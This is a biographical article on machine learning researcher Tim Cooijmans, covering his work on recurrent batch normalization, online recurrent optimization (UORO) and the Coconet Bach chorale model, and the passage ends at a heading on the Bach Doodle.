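# Tim Cooijmans: a research career from recurrent networks to opponent shaping

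## Education and batch normalization for recurrent networks, to 2016

Tim Cooijmans is a machine learning researcher who earned his doctorate at Mila, the artificial intelligence institute in Montreal, and now works at the nonprofit Basis. He is the first author of a 2016 paper on a method for stabilizing recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and a co-author of the model behind Google's Bach Doodle. His more recent papers are mostly about reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error to increase its total reward) in games where several agents learn at once.

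### Maastricht, CERN and Mila

According to his CV, Cooijmans worked as a software developer in the Netherlands before university. He took a bachelor's degree in knowledge engineering at Maastricht University (2009–2013), with a prize-winning thesis in high-dimensional statistics, and then a master's in operations research there (2013–2016). The master's included two internships of a year each. In the first, at CERN in 2014 and 2015, he developed tools around the simulation program FLUKA to predict radioactivity in the experiment caverns of the Large Hadron Collider.

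Cooijmans did his second internship at Mila in 2015 and 2016, working with Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio. He stayed for a doctorate in computer science at the Université de Montréal, from 2016 to 2023. Courville co-authored most of the machine learning papers on Cooijmans's CV. Cooijmans also interned at Google Brain in 2016 and DeepMind in 2017. Mila now lists him among its alumni.

*Dynamic Capacity Networks* (Almahairi, Ballas and colleagues, 2015), an early Mila project with Cooijmans as third author, aimed to reduce wasted computation in image recognition. It applied a small set of layers to the whole image and a larger set only to the few patches most likely to affect the answer. On handwritten digits hidden in clutter, its error rate was 1.39%, against 1.70% when the larger set was applied everywhere, and it used about a third of the multiplications.

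He also contributed code to Theano, the Montreal software library that much of the group's work ran on. His contributions were mainly routines for multiplying many matrices at once on graphics processors. Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) name him among its developers in *Theano*. The library's development ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023).

### Why recurrent networks are hard to train

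Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. A training algorithm computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

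A recurrent neural network (RNN) applies the same parameters at every step of a sequence and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In its simplest form:

hₜ = tanh(Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the input at step t and hₜ is the new hidden state. Wₕ and Wₓ are parameter matrices, b is a parameter vector, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The recurrent term, Wₕhₜ₋₁, carries information from earlier steps, and Wₓxₜ is the input term.

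The standard way to compute the gradient of such a network is backpropagation through time (BPTT). It runs the network forward over the sequence, then works backward from the loss, using the chain rule to find how much each earlier state contributed. Each step back multiplies the gradient by another factor, which depends on Wₕ and on the slope of tanh at that step. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly fourteen thousand times larger. If the gradient vanishes, the network cannot learn that something early in the sequence mattered at the end, and if it explodes, the updates become so large that training breaks down.

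The LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997, eases the vanishing problem by adding a memory cell cₜ:

(f, i, o, g) = Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ + b

cₜ = σ(f) ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + σ(i) ⊙ tanh(g)

hₜ = σ(o) ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first line produces four vectors, three of which are gates. The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory is kept, i controls how much of the new content g enters the cell, and o controls how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. The second line is important because it updates the cell mostly by addition, so as long as f stays near 1, the gradient can pass back through many steps without shrinking much.

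Batch normalization came from a different part of the field. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 for feedforward networks, in which data pass through a stack of layers once, with no loop. It rescales each internal value z using the mean and variance of that value over the current batch of examples:

BN(z) = β + γ · (z − mean) / √(variance + ε)

The network learns the scale γ and the shift β, and the constant ε prevents division by zero. After training, fixed averages over the training set replace the batch statistics, so that a prediction no longer depends on the other examples in the batch. Feedforward networks trained much faster with batch normalization. The usual explanation in 2016 was that without it, each layer has to keep adapting to shifts in the values it receives from the layers below. An RNN unrolled over a hundred steps resembles a feedforward network a hundred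 layers deep, so one would expect batch normalization to help there too, most of all in the connection from one time step to the next.

### Normalizing between time steps

The first attempt in Montreal to apply batch normalization to recurrent networks failed. In *Batch Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks*, Laurent, Pereyra and colleagues (2015) trained a stack of three simple recurrent layers to predict the next character of English text, normalizing the whole sum Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ at each step. Over 52 runs with randomly drawn settings, the normalized networks performed slightly worse than the ordinary ones or at best equally well, except where the learning rate was so high that the ordinary network broke down. The group then normalized only the input term. This sped up training but led the networks to overfit. On one word-prediction task, their largest LSTM improved on the training text but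 got clearly worse on held-out text.

Laurent and colleagues guessed that normalization failed inside the recurrence because it estimates new statistics at every step, or because repeatedly applying γ and β might make gradients explode or vanish.

César Laurent then joined Cooijmans, Nicolas Ballas, Çağlar Gülçehre and Courville in a second attempt. Cooijmans, Ballas and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Batch Normalization*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2017, changed the LSTM equations in three places:

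(f, i, o, g) = BN(Wₕhₜ₋₁) + BN(Wₓxₜ) + b

cₜ = σ(f) ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + σ(i) ⊙ tanh(g)

hₜ = σ(o) ⊙ tanh(BN(cₜ))

"Recurrent Batch Normalization" normalizes the recurrent term and the input term separately. Each has its own scale γ, so the network can learn how much weight to give the past relative to the present, which normalizing their sum would not allow. The paper fixes the shift β at zero in both terms because the bias b already provides a shift.

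The second line is the ordinary LSTM update, without normalization. Normalizing there would rescale the memory at every step and interfere with the additive path that keeps gradients from vanishing. The third line normalizes the cell's contents only to compute the hidden state, so the cell state passes to the next step unnormalized.

The method keeps a separate mean and variance for each time step. Cooijmans and colleagues also tried sharing these statistics across time, as an RNN shares its parameters, but this badly hurt performance. The hidden values settle into a stable distribution after a while, but their statistics are quite different in the first steps of a sequence, so an average over all steps fits those early steps poorly. If a test sequence is longer than any training sequence, the method uses the statistics from the last time step seen in training for the extra steps. This worked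 well on longer stretches of text.

Laurent's group had already kept a separate mean and variance for each time step in the failed experiments, so separate statistics cannot fully explain the later success. Cooijmans and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to the starting value of γ.

Common practice was to normalize to a variance of one, which means starting γ at 1. The trouble lies in the slope of tanh. Near zero the slope is close to 1, but it falls toward 0 as the input grows in either direction. For normally distributed inputs, one can calculate that the mean slope is about 0.61 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.99 when it is 0.1. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 0.61 leaves roughly 10⁻²² of the signal, while a factor of 0.99 leaves more than a third. (This is only a rough guide, since the weight matrix and the normalization itself also enter the product. A γ of 0.1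 does not by itself cut the gradient tenfold at each step, because the normalization also divides by the current spread of the values, and that spread is small when the hidden state is small.)

Cooijmans and his co-authors checked the idea by measuring the gradient as it passed back through time in a simple normalized RNN. It quickly went to zero with a large γ but stayed nearly constant with a small one. They called the link to the slope of tanh a conjecture. They recommended starting γ at 0.1, and found that values of 0.01 or lower made training unstable.

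### Results and limits

The group compared the normalized LSTM with an ordinary one on several tasks, trying the same range of settings for both. In the MNIST tasks, the network reads the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, then identifies the digit. The permuted version shuffles the pixels into a fixed random order, which scatters related pixels far apart in the sequence. On Penn Treebank and text8, two collections of English text, the network predicts the next character. The score on these text tasks is the average number of bits needed to encode each character, so lower is better.

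| Task | Measure | LSTM | Normalized LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels in order | accuracy | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, pixels permuted | accuracy | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Penn Treebank | bits per character | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| text8 | bits per character | 1.43 | 1.36 |
| CNN question answering | test error | 45.0% | 36.3% (with further changes) |

(The text8 figures are those of the final version of the paper. An earlier draft gave 1.39 for the normalized network.)

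The permuted digits are the most convincing result. The task is hard because it requires long-range memory, and the normalized network scored more than five points higher than an otherwise similar LSTM. It also beat the best earlier result in the paper's comparison, 94.0%. There was almost no room for improvement when the pixels were presented in order. The normalized networks also trained faster on every task, which was the original purpose of batch normalization.

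In the question-answering task, the network reads a CNN news story and fills in a missing name in a sentence about it. Error fell from 45.0% to 36.3%, apparently the largest gain in the table, but batch normalization may not account for all of it. The better network also read the text in both directions, normalized the attention mechanism (the part that picks out relevant words), and handled stories of different lengths more carefully.

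A smaller experiment on shortened stories separates the effects of these changes. Switching to the normalized LSTM alone lowered the best validation error from 50.3% to 49.5%. Normalizing the attention as well gave 50.0%, though training was faster. The careful treatment of story length reduced the error to 47.1%, and reading in both directions reduced it to 43.9%, close to the 43% floor imposed by the shortening. The last two networks also used a different learning rate and batch size. So normalization inside the recurrence accounts for less than a point of the accuracy gain in this experiment, at least when added without tuning. The ordinary LSTM was also a weak baseline, since the original published model for this task had a test error of 37.0%, only 0.7 points higher than the best normalized network's.

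When the pixels of each digit are read in order, the first hundred or so are almost always black, so every example in the batch has the same hidden state and the variance is zero. Batch normalization then divides by a number close to zero at every step, which makes the gradient explode. Cooijmans and his coauthors avoided this by adding noise to the initial hidden state, which did not seem to hurt. In question answering, the usual practice of padding short texts with zeros also distorts the batch statistics.

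The other problem is that larger starting values of γ clearly slowed learning on the permuted digits, as the theory predicts, but made no difference on Penn Treebank. Cooijmans and colleagues gave the sensible explanation that a network predicting every character gets a learning signal at each step and can start from short-range patterns, whereas the digit task gives a single signal at the end, which has to travel back through the whole sequence.

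But their explanation of the earlier failure is incomplete. Laurent's group had failed on character prediction with Penn Treebank, using sequences of the same length, and on that task the starting scale of γ turned out not to matter. The two experiments used different networks, simple recurrent layers in 2015 and an LSTM in 2016, so the comparison is not conclusive. Still, something besides γ probably made the difference on that task, perhaps the LSTM's protected cell or the separate normalization of the two terms. No experiment in either paper isolates the effects of these.

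### The claim to be first, and layer normalization

In his CV, Cooijmans describes the paper as "the first successful use of normalization in RNN transitions". The claim holds, but narrowly. The paper went online at the end of March 2016, and on 12 April Liao and Poggio (2016) reported much the same finding in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*. They found that sharing normalization statistics across time hurt performance, and that computing a separate mean and standard deviation for each step, which they called "time-specific normalization", restored it.

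Liao and Poggio do not cite the Montreal paper and appear to have reached the idea of separate statistics for each time step independently. Their setting was easier in one respect, because their image recognition networks ran for only about ten steps. They noted that a procedure that has to list every time step in advance would need changes for other tasks. Cooijmans and colleagues worked with sequences of up to 784 steps and had a rule for handling longer ones. It is fair to credit them with the first success on long sequences, though Laurent's group had used separate statistics for each step before either paper.

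*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016), the more consequential rival, came in July. It cites recurrent batch normalization as earlier work, so it does not claim to be first. It changes which numbers go into the mean and variance. Batch normalization averages over the examples in the batch for each unit, whereas layer normalization averages over all the units in the layer for each example.

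That removes most of the awkward parts of the recurrent method. There are no statistics to store for each time step and no special rule for long sequences. The computation is the same in training and in use, and it works even with a batch of one. Inputs that are the same across a batch also cause no problems, because the examples no longer affect one another.

Ba and colleagues tested the two methods side by side on the shortened CNN stories, starting from Cooijmans's own public code and prepared data. Layer normalization trained faster and reached a lower validation error than the ordinary network and both batch-normalized versions then available. It also did better with a starting scale of 1 than with 0.1, so the careful choice of γ that the Montreal group had stressed was not needed. The comparison does not cover the two stronger variants in the final version of Cooijmans's paper, and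 neither group reported test results on the shortened stories. Even so, the practical case for layer normalization in recurrent networks was strong, and it did not depend on a point or two of accuracy. (In convolutional networks for images, Ba and colleagues found that batch normalization still worked better.)

Two of Cooijmans's co-authors, Laurent and Ballas, kept working on the problem. In *Recurrent Normalization Propagation* (2017), they reported a method that performed at least as well as the other recurrent normalization schemes and ran faster. However, layer normalization became the method in wide use. After 2017, transformers replaced recurrent networks in most language work. They process all the positions of a text in parallel during training and have no hidden state to carry from step to step. They generally use layer normalization or a simplified form that skips subtracting the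 mean, so recurrent batch normalization is little used in that work.

Later work on recurrent networks adopted the Montreal design's placement of normalization more than its batch statistics. Ba and colleagues' layer-normalized LSTM normalizes the recurrent term, the input term and the cell's output but not the cell update, exactly as the Montreal design does. *iRNN* (2021), for example, which adapts recurrent networks to run on integer arithmetic, uses Ba and colleagues' version.

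## Assigning credit over long sequences, 2016-2019

Recurrent batch normalization kept gradients usable over sequences of up to 784 steps. Cooijmans began working with much longer sequences in the summer of 2016, as an intern at Magenta, Google's music generation project. Most of the team worked with notes and scores, but he chose to model raw audio because notation leaves out timbre and phrasing. Even at a low sampling rate of 11 kHz, one second of audio is a sequence of 11,000 numbers.

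### Waybackprop

BPTT must store each hidden state from the forward pass until the backward pass has used it, so its memory use grows with the length of the sequence. The usual remedy is truncated BPTT, which cuts the sequence into pieces, typically of 50 to 1,000 steps. It carries the hidden state from each piece to the next but stops the gradient at the cut, so the network can still hold information from before the cut but no gradient trains it to do so. For a sequence sampled at 11 kHz, a piece of 1,000 steps lasts less than a tenth of a second.

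In *Waybackprop*, a June 2017 Magenta blog post, Cooijmans described a way to send gradients further back through a sequence. He started from the existing clockwork RNN, which stacks recurrent layers that run at different speeds. In his example, the bottom layer updates at every step, the middle layer every three steps and the top layer every nine. He added a separate gradient cut-off for each layer. The gradient travels back at most three steps through the bottom layer, while the same few updates in the top layer cover a much longer stretch of sound.

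Each layer then needs only about three states in memory, and each added layer triples the number of steps covered. At that rate, thirteen layers would cover more than a million steps while storing about forty states. Memory therefore grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

The scheme was easy to write down but hard to run in TensorFlow and Theano, the software libraries Cooijmans used. They gave every pass through a long loop the same gradient graph, so he could not cut the gradient at different places for different layers. He had to write out part of the loop explicitly. The resulting graph had millions of nodes and took 200 GB of memory, and the debugging tools broke down. After he left Google he no longer had the machines to run it, and the project, in his words, "kind of collapsed under its own weight".

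The results he did get were negative. Sending gradients back over longer distances, up to a million steps, did not improve the modelling of audio or text, and he got decent sound only by overfitting to a single short example. He published no figures, so it is hard to judge how thorough the test was. (On his CV, Cooijmans lists the post under the more hopeful description "unlocking long-term dependencies".)

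Cooijmans still believed that the idea should help in principle, and that memory was only one of several obstacles, of which vanishing gradients are the best known. He also blamed the tasks. Standard text benchmarks look like one long sequence but consist of short, unrelated passages joined together, so they contain little long-range structure to learn. The training objective makes this worse because it only measures how well a model predicts the next step. In a smooth signal, a model can score well by just repeating the current sample, but it would then generate silence.

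Long-range dependencies are also abstract. Two characters three sentences apart are uncorrelated, and any connection between them runs through something like the subject of the text. If a network has not yet learned to represent the subject, long-range gradients have no representation to act on and vanish, even if the recurrent weights are well-behaved. Finally, training rewards only the exact continuation found in the data, and not others that would be just as good, which puts more weight on surface detail.

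Cooijmans wrote that none of these points was new, and he called for experiments to separate the obstacles. His own experiments could not do this, because each obstacle would produce the same negative result. He noted that two other systems, WaveNet and SampleRNN, had modelled audio successfully with the same waveform representation, so the representation alone does not explain the failure.

### Carrying the gradient forward

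In the same post, Cooijmans wrote that repeatedly running a network forward and backing it up again "seems like a silly thing to do", and pointed to research on online methods, which update the parameters at every step. He turned to these methods next, during a 2017 internship at DeepMind in London under James Martens. The project they began there became their paper *On the Variance of Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (2019).

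Cooijmans also summarized the work on his personal blog that February. (The blog's other post from that month, Cooijmans's *Momentum, Curveball, and Nesterov Acceleration* (2019), concerns Curveball, an optimization method that works with an approximation of the loss. He showed that if one uses the loss itself, the basic method becomes practically the same as Nesterov momentum, a standard technique.)

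The classic online method is real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), which Ronald Williams and David Zipser published in 1989. It keeps a running record of how much each hidden unit would change if each parameter had been slightly different throughout the past. The record is a matrix Gₜ with one row per hidden unit and one column per parameter. At each step RTRL updates it:

Gₜ = JₜGₜ₋₁ + Dₜ

Here Jₜ measures how the hidden state depends on the previous hidden state, and Dₜ measures how it depends directly on the parameters at step t. Multiplying the gradient of the current loss with respect to the hidden state by Gₜ gives the parameter gradient immediately. There is no backward run and no history to store. (The record is always slightly out of date, because each update changes the parameters that earlier entries relied on. With a small enough learning rate this mostly does not matter.)

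RTRL is hard to use because Gₜ is so large. A simple network with H hidden units has on the order of H² parameters, so the matrix has on the order of H³ entries, and multiplying it by Jₜ takes on the order of H⁴ operations. For H = 1,000, that means a billion entries, or about 4 GB at ordinary precision, for every sequence in the batch. Each time step takes about a trillion multiplications, compared with about a million for BPTT, which passes back only a vector of H numbers. Even for "a meager 100 hidden units", as Cooijmans put it on his blog, RTRL needs 10,000 times as much computation as BPTT.

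### A cheap random estimate

Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization*, replaced the giant matrix Gₜ with a random estimate that is correct on average. Their algorithm, UORO, keeps one column vector and one row vector, whose product is the estimate. Cooijmans and Martens gave a simpler derivation in two steps.

Written out in full, Gₜ is a sum of products AₛDₛ, one for each past step s. Dₛ is the direct effect of the parameters at step s, and Aₛ carries that effect forward to the present. The first step is a random projection across the hidden units. Draw a vector νₛ of H random signs, each +1 or −1, and insert it between the two matrices:

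AₛDₛ ≈ (Aₛνₛ)(νₛᵀDₛ)

This works because the matrix νₛνₛᵀ has ones on its diagonal and every other entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average is the identity matrix, which leaves the product unchanged. Aₛνₛ is a single column and νₛᵀDₛ is a single row, so both are small. In effect, the algorithm picks one random direction in which the hidden state might change and computes the gradient only along that direction.

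One would still have to keep a separate column and row for every past step. The second step removes this need with another random sign, τₛ, for each time step. Add up all the columns, add up all the rows, and multiply only the totals:

pₜ = Σ τₛAₛνₛ

rₜ = Σ τₛνₛᵀDₛ

Gₜ ≈ pₜrₜ

Suppose, for example, that the correct sum is 2×5 + 3×7 = 31. If the two random signs agree, the estimate is (2+3)(5+7) = 60. If they differ, it is (2−3)(5−7) = 2. The estimate is unbiased because these average to 31, but each draw is off by 29. The error comes from the wrong pairings, 2×7 and 3×5, which the signs cancel only on average. The number of wrong pairings grows from two with two time steps to 9,900 with a hundred.

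UORO updates both totals at every step. Each update takes time of order H², and the storage needed does not grow with the length of the sequence. Unlike truncated BPTT, UORO gives an estimate with no systematic error. Tallec and Ollivier tested this on a task with 23 units in which a parameter pushes the output up in the short term and down in the long term. UORO solved the task, while truncated BPTT accounted for only the short-term effect and moved the parameter the wrong way unless it reached back at least 200 steps.

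The comparison was closer on a task that required counting characters. UORO did better with one type of recurrent network, but truncated BPTT over 16 steps reached a slightly lower loss with an LSTM (0.144 against 0.147 bits per character). The noise also means UORO needs smaller learning rates, and it can fail to converge unless they shrink over time.

### The variance analysis

UORO already included a way to reduce the noise. For example, the sign trick estimates the sum 10×1 + 1×10 = 20 as either 121 or −81, because the wrong pairing 10×10 is so large. If each pair is first rescaled so that its two factors are equal, both 10×1 and 1×10 become √10×√10, and the estimates become 40 and 0. The average is still 20, but the error drops from 101 to 20. UORO does something similar at each step, multiplying the column total by a factor and dividing the row total by the same factor.

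Cooijmans and Martens found two weaknesses in this rescaling. First, it is greedy. UORO has already merged all past contributions into one total, so it can only scale them by a single factor, although they fade at different rates. Second, the rescaling minimizes the variance of each estimate of Gₜ, but learning depends on the variance of the total gradient estimate, which is summed over many steps. The estimates from different steps use the same random vectors, so their errors are correlated, and the variance of the total is not the sum of the separate variances.

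They derived a formula for that variance and a new rescaling to reduce it. The rescaling combines a number for each time step with a fixed matrix that reshapes the random noise across hidden units. Optimizing both together proved intractable, so they optimized each with the other held fixed.

The best matrix depends on another matrix, B, which describes how strongly future losses respond to changes inside the network in different directions. If λ₁, …, λ_H are B's eigenvalues (the strengths of response along its main directions), the optimal reshaping lowers the relevant part of the variance from H(λ₁ + … + λ_H) to (√λ₁ + … + √λ_H)². With two eigenvalues, 100 and 1, this part falls from 202 to 121. If all the eigenvalues are equal, there is no gain.

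To test the theory, Cooijmans and Martens trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, reading one row of pixels at a time and guessing the digit after every row. They compared the old and new time-step factors, each with and without the new matrix, in ten runs per setting. Training clearly improved with both the new factors and the new matrix, but the advantage seemed to disappear with only one of them. They suggested that the old factors and the new matrix may work against each other because they minimize different quantities. The theory's formula matched the measured variance for the new factors but overestimated it for the old ones, which violate one of the formula's assumptions.

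This experiment confirms the analysis but does not provide a usable algorithm, because B depends on gradients from the future, which an online method does not have. The sequences were only 28 steps long, so the pair could compute everything exactly with BPTT, the method that UORO is meant to replace. They also derived a practical estimator of B that uses the same random tricks as UORO, but it was too noisy to improve training. On his blog Cooijmans wrote that it "fared poorly in practice, as one might have guessed". He thought a rougher, less noisy choice of matrix might work better, since any invertible matrix keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, but concluded that "much work remains to be done".

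### Skipping the projection across units

A more usable result came from dropping the random projection across hidden units, one of the two random steps. At a single time step, the gradient for a weight matrix is already the product of a column (the gradient at the units' summed inputs) and a row (the values that the weights multiply), so random signs across time are enough.

This cuts the main part of the variance by a factor of about H. It also multiplies the computing time by about H, because the algorithm carries forward a matrix instead of the vector used in UORO.

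| Method | Storage | Time per step | Time per step at H = 1,000 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPTT over T steps | T × H | H² | 10⁶ | exact, after a backward run |
| RTRL | H³ | H⁴ | 10¹² | exact, apart from parameter changes |
| UORO | H² | H² | 10⁶ | unbiased, very noisy |
| UORO without the projection | H² | H³ | 10⁹ | unbiased, less noisy |

(Storage and times are orders of magnitude and leave out constant factors.)

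Cooijmans and Martens tested the variant on a network with 50 hidden units that had to repeat a random stream of bits after a delay of four steps. The variant learned better than standard UORO, as the theory predicted. Averaging H independent copies of UORO would reduce the variance by the same factor for the same computing time, but it would take H times the memory, so the variant's advantage is that it saves memory. Asier Mujika, Florian Meier and Angelika Steger had found the same algorithm independently and published it in 2018.

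### The link to REINFORCE

The paper's last result connects UORO to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE adds randomness to an agent's choices and makes the choices that led to good outcomes more likely, without needing to differentiate the outcome itself.

Cooijmans and Martens applied it to a recurrent network by adding random noise of size σ to the hidden state at each step. REINFORCE multiplies the resulting loss by a running total that is the same as UORO's row total rₜ, except for a factor of 1/σ. If σ is small, the loss is roughly L₀, its value without noise, plus σ times the combined effect of all the noise so far. The product is then:

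REINFORCE estimate ≈ L₀rₜ/σ + UORO estimate

As σ goes to zero, the second term becomes exactly the UORO estimate without rescaling. The first term averages to zero, but its variance goes to infinity. Practitioners already reduce this variance by subtracting a guess at L₀, called a baseline, from the loss. Through this connection, the matrix that reshapes UORO's noise corresponds to a choice of distribution for an agent's exploratory noise. The variance analysis could in principle also improve REINFORCE, but Cooijmans and Martens did not test this.

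### Online recurrent learning since then

UORO is now mainly a point of comparison for newer methods. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) lists it in a table of RTRL approximations with "high variance" as its constraint, the problem Cooijmans and Martens set out to solve.

Shalev-Merin (2026), in *Immediate Derivatives Suffice for Online Recurrent Adaptation*, compared UORO with simpler methods for adapting a recurrent network to recordings from brain electrodes whose signals had drifted over seven months. UORO scored 14.7% on a measure of how much performance the network recovered. Ignoring the past entirely, by keeping only Dₜ and dropping JₜGₜ₋₁, scored 41.7%, and adjusting only the output layer scored 22.0%. The harm from UORO's noise apparently outweighed the benefit of its information about the past.

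On a simple sine-wave task, UORO came close to matching the method that ignores the past. Shalev-Merin did not test longer dependencies, which are the reason to use UORO. An unbiased estimate of the gradient from the past can help little on a task that a network can adapt to without that gradient.

Other researchers have reduced the computation that exact RTRL needs by changing the network. Farr, Reddi and colleagues used a layer in which each hidden unit feeds back only into itself, so almost all of Gₜ is zero and the computation for RTRL grows only in proportion to the number of parameters (*Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, 2026). They trained agents to remember a cue and reproduce it later, learning from each step as it came. Agents trained with BPTT truncated to a single step failed at delays beyond 16 steps, while the same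 kind of network trained with exact RTRL stayed near the maximum score up to 48 steps and got worse at 64. The method used only one recurrent layer, and Farr and colleagues describe RTRL for several layers as an open challenge.

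## Music models: Coconet, the Bach Doodle and later collaborations, 2016-2025

Cooijmans's experiments with raw audio at Magenta produced little, but another project from the same internship was much more successful. Magenta, part of Google Brain, had launched that summer, in 2016, and Cooijmans worked there with Douglas Eck and Fred Bertsch. At the time the team's models wrote only single melodies. The new project was a model of counterpoint, in which several melodies have to make sense on their own and sound good together.

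Coconet learned from J.S. Bach's chorales, which are hymn settings for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. *Counterpoint by Convolution* (2019), by Cheng-Zhi Anna Huang, Cooijmans, Adam Roberts, Courville and Eck, describes how the model works. They had presented the paper at the ISMIR music conference in 2017.

### Learning to restore missing notes

Coconet represents a score as four piano rolls, one for each voice. A piano roll is a grid with time running across and pitch running up, in which a 1 marks the pitch the voice sings at that moment. Each time step lasts a sixteenth note, and each voice sings exactly one of 53 pitches at every step. Eight measures have 128 steps, so the model handles 4 × 128 = 512 notes.

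In training, the program takes a passage of Bach, picks at random how many notes to erase and which ones, and has the network predict them from the rest. The input includes a second grid for each voice, called a mask, which marks the notes that are known. For every erased note the network outputs a probability for each pitch, and training minimizes

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(erased note | remaining notes)

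where n is the number of erased notes and the sum runs over all of them.

This procedure amounts to training a very large number of models at once. The usual way to model a sequence is to split its probability into steps. For three notes in time order, that gives

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

One could equally start with the last note or the middle one, and three notes can be ordered in six ways. Each order uses a different set of conditional probabilities, but the sets overlap. A network that can predict any note from any set of other notes therefore covers all the orders. Benigno Uria, Iain Murray and Hugo Larochelle had introduced this idea in 2014 as orderless NADE (neural autoregressive distribution estimator), and Coconet has the same structure. This approach suits music because a composer may have only a melody, or only a beginning and an end.

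The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters at every position in the grid. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the rules of counterpoint mostly concern nearby notes and change little when a passage moves to another measure or pitch. The network has 64 layers and uses batch normalization, with statistics shared across time and pitch. Cooijmans's earlier recurrent version of batch normalization needed separate statistics for each time step.

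### Composing by erasing and rewriting

The standard way to generate from an orderless NADE is to choose a random order and fill in the notes one by one, never changing a note afterwards. With Coconet this gave poor music. The first notes are the hardest because the network has to choose them with almost no context. If it chooses badly, every later prediction depends on a context unlike anything in Bach, and the errors accumulate.

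Coconet instead uses blocked Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly erases a random block of notes and redraws them given the rest. Rewriting helps because the network's predictions are worse when little of the score is known, and rewriting mostly avoids those cases. If all the predictions were accurate and consistent with one another, the two methods would sample from the same distribution, and rewriting would only waste time. Coconet redraws notes in blocks because neighbouring sixteenth notes are strongly correlated, so redrawing them one at a time would take many steps to break up a long-held note.

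Redrawing a block properly, one note after another, would take hundreds of runs of the network for each rewrite. Coconet uses a shortcut that Li Yao and colleagues had proposed in 2014. It draws all the erased notes at once, as if they did not depend on each other, and makes the blocks smaller over time. At step n of N, it erases each note with probability

αₙ = max(α_min, α_max − n(α_max − α_min)/(ηN))

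where η is the fraction of the run over which the probability falls from α_max to α_min.

If a user supplies two measures of melody, the soprano line stays fixed, which leaves 3 × 32 = 96 notes to find. The network first predicts all 96 from the melody alone, and the program draws a pitch for each. This first draft is usually nonsense. For example, a G in the melody fits both a C major chord (C, E, G) and a G major chord (G, B, D), so the tenor may get a C from the first chord and the alto a B from the second, and those two notes clash.

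The program then erases most of the lower voices, keeping a few notes at random, and runs the network again. If the C is kept, B becomes less likely in the alto and E more likely. If α falls from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, the program redraws about 86 notes per step at the start and about 10 at the end, when the network's input includes nearly the whole score.

Stefaan De Rycke, a musician friend of the team, tried to make Coconet fail with a version of "Ode to Joy" that abruptly changes key at the end. According to Magenta, the rewriting allowed the model to find a harmonization that fit the key change. This is a single example, with no one-pass version for comparison.

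### How well it worked

The paper's first test measured how much probability Coconet assigns to Bach chorales it had not trained on. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods per time step, so lower is better. The main comparison model, RNN-NADE, combines a recurrent network with a model of each chord. The figures below are for the group's own version of RNN-NADE.

| Model | Quarter-note steps | Eighth-note steps | Sixteenth-note steps |
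|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-NADE, in time order | 5.03 | 3.78 | 2.05 |
| Coconet, in time order | 7.79 | 4.21 | 2.22 |
| Coconet, in random orders | 5.03 | 1.84 | 0.57 |

Coconet loses at every resolution in time order, which is the like-for-like comparison. It scores far better in the last row, but the random-order scores are also too generous. The group averaged the probabilities from five orders separately at each time step, so a step scores well if any of the five had already revealed its neighbours. For example, if two notes are always equal, with two equally likely pitches, each possible pair has a true probability of 1/2. Averaging a forward and a backward order note by note gives each note 3/4, and the pair 9/16. The table is therefore weak evidence that Coconet is the better model of Bach.

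The evidence for rewriting is stronger. Huang and colleagues generated short pieces in different ways and had the model score them, with lower scores being better. Pieces written in one pass scored 1.09. Rewriting blocks note by note gave steadily better scores as more of the piece was kept each time, from 1.08 with 5% kept to 0.74 with half kept. This fits the explanation that the model predicts less well from little context. The shortcut did best, at 0.52, although Yao's group had regarded it as only an approximation that saved computation. Its shrinking blocks probably help, because the last rewrites keep most of the piece.

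Real chorales scored 0.57 in the earlier test, on longer excerpts, so the rewritten pieces were if anything slightly more predictable than Bach. A good score from the model does not mean good music, so the group also ran a listening test on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Listeners heard two 34-second clips and rated which was more Bach-like. The group used four clips each from Bach, one-pass sampling and rewriting, and collected 96 ratings.

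Listeners found the rewritten music significantly more Bach-like than the one-pass music. They also preferred Bach to the one-pass music, but the test found no significant difference between Bach and the rewritten music. With about 32 ratings for each pairing and only four clips per source, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. (The paper gives p < 0.001 for the overall difference among the three, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.002. This does not affect the conclusion.)

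A team at Amazon Web Services later kept the idea of revising a score but replaced Gibbs sampling with a model that adds and removes notes one at a time, so that it can correct its own mistakes. In *Generating Music with a Self-Correcting Non-Chronological Autoregressive Model* (2020), they reported better results than both orderless NADE and Gibbs sampling, on quantitative measures and in a survey of listeners.

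### The Bach Doodle

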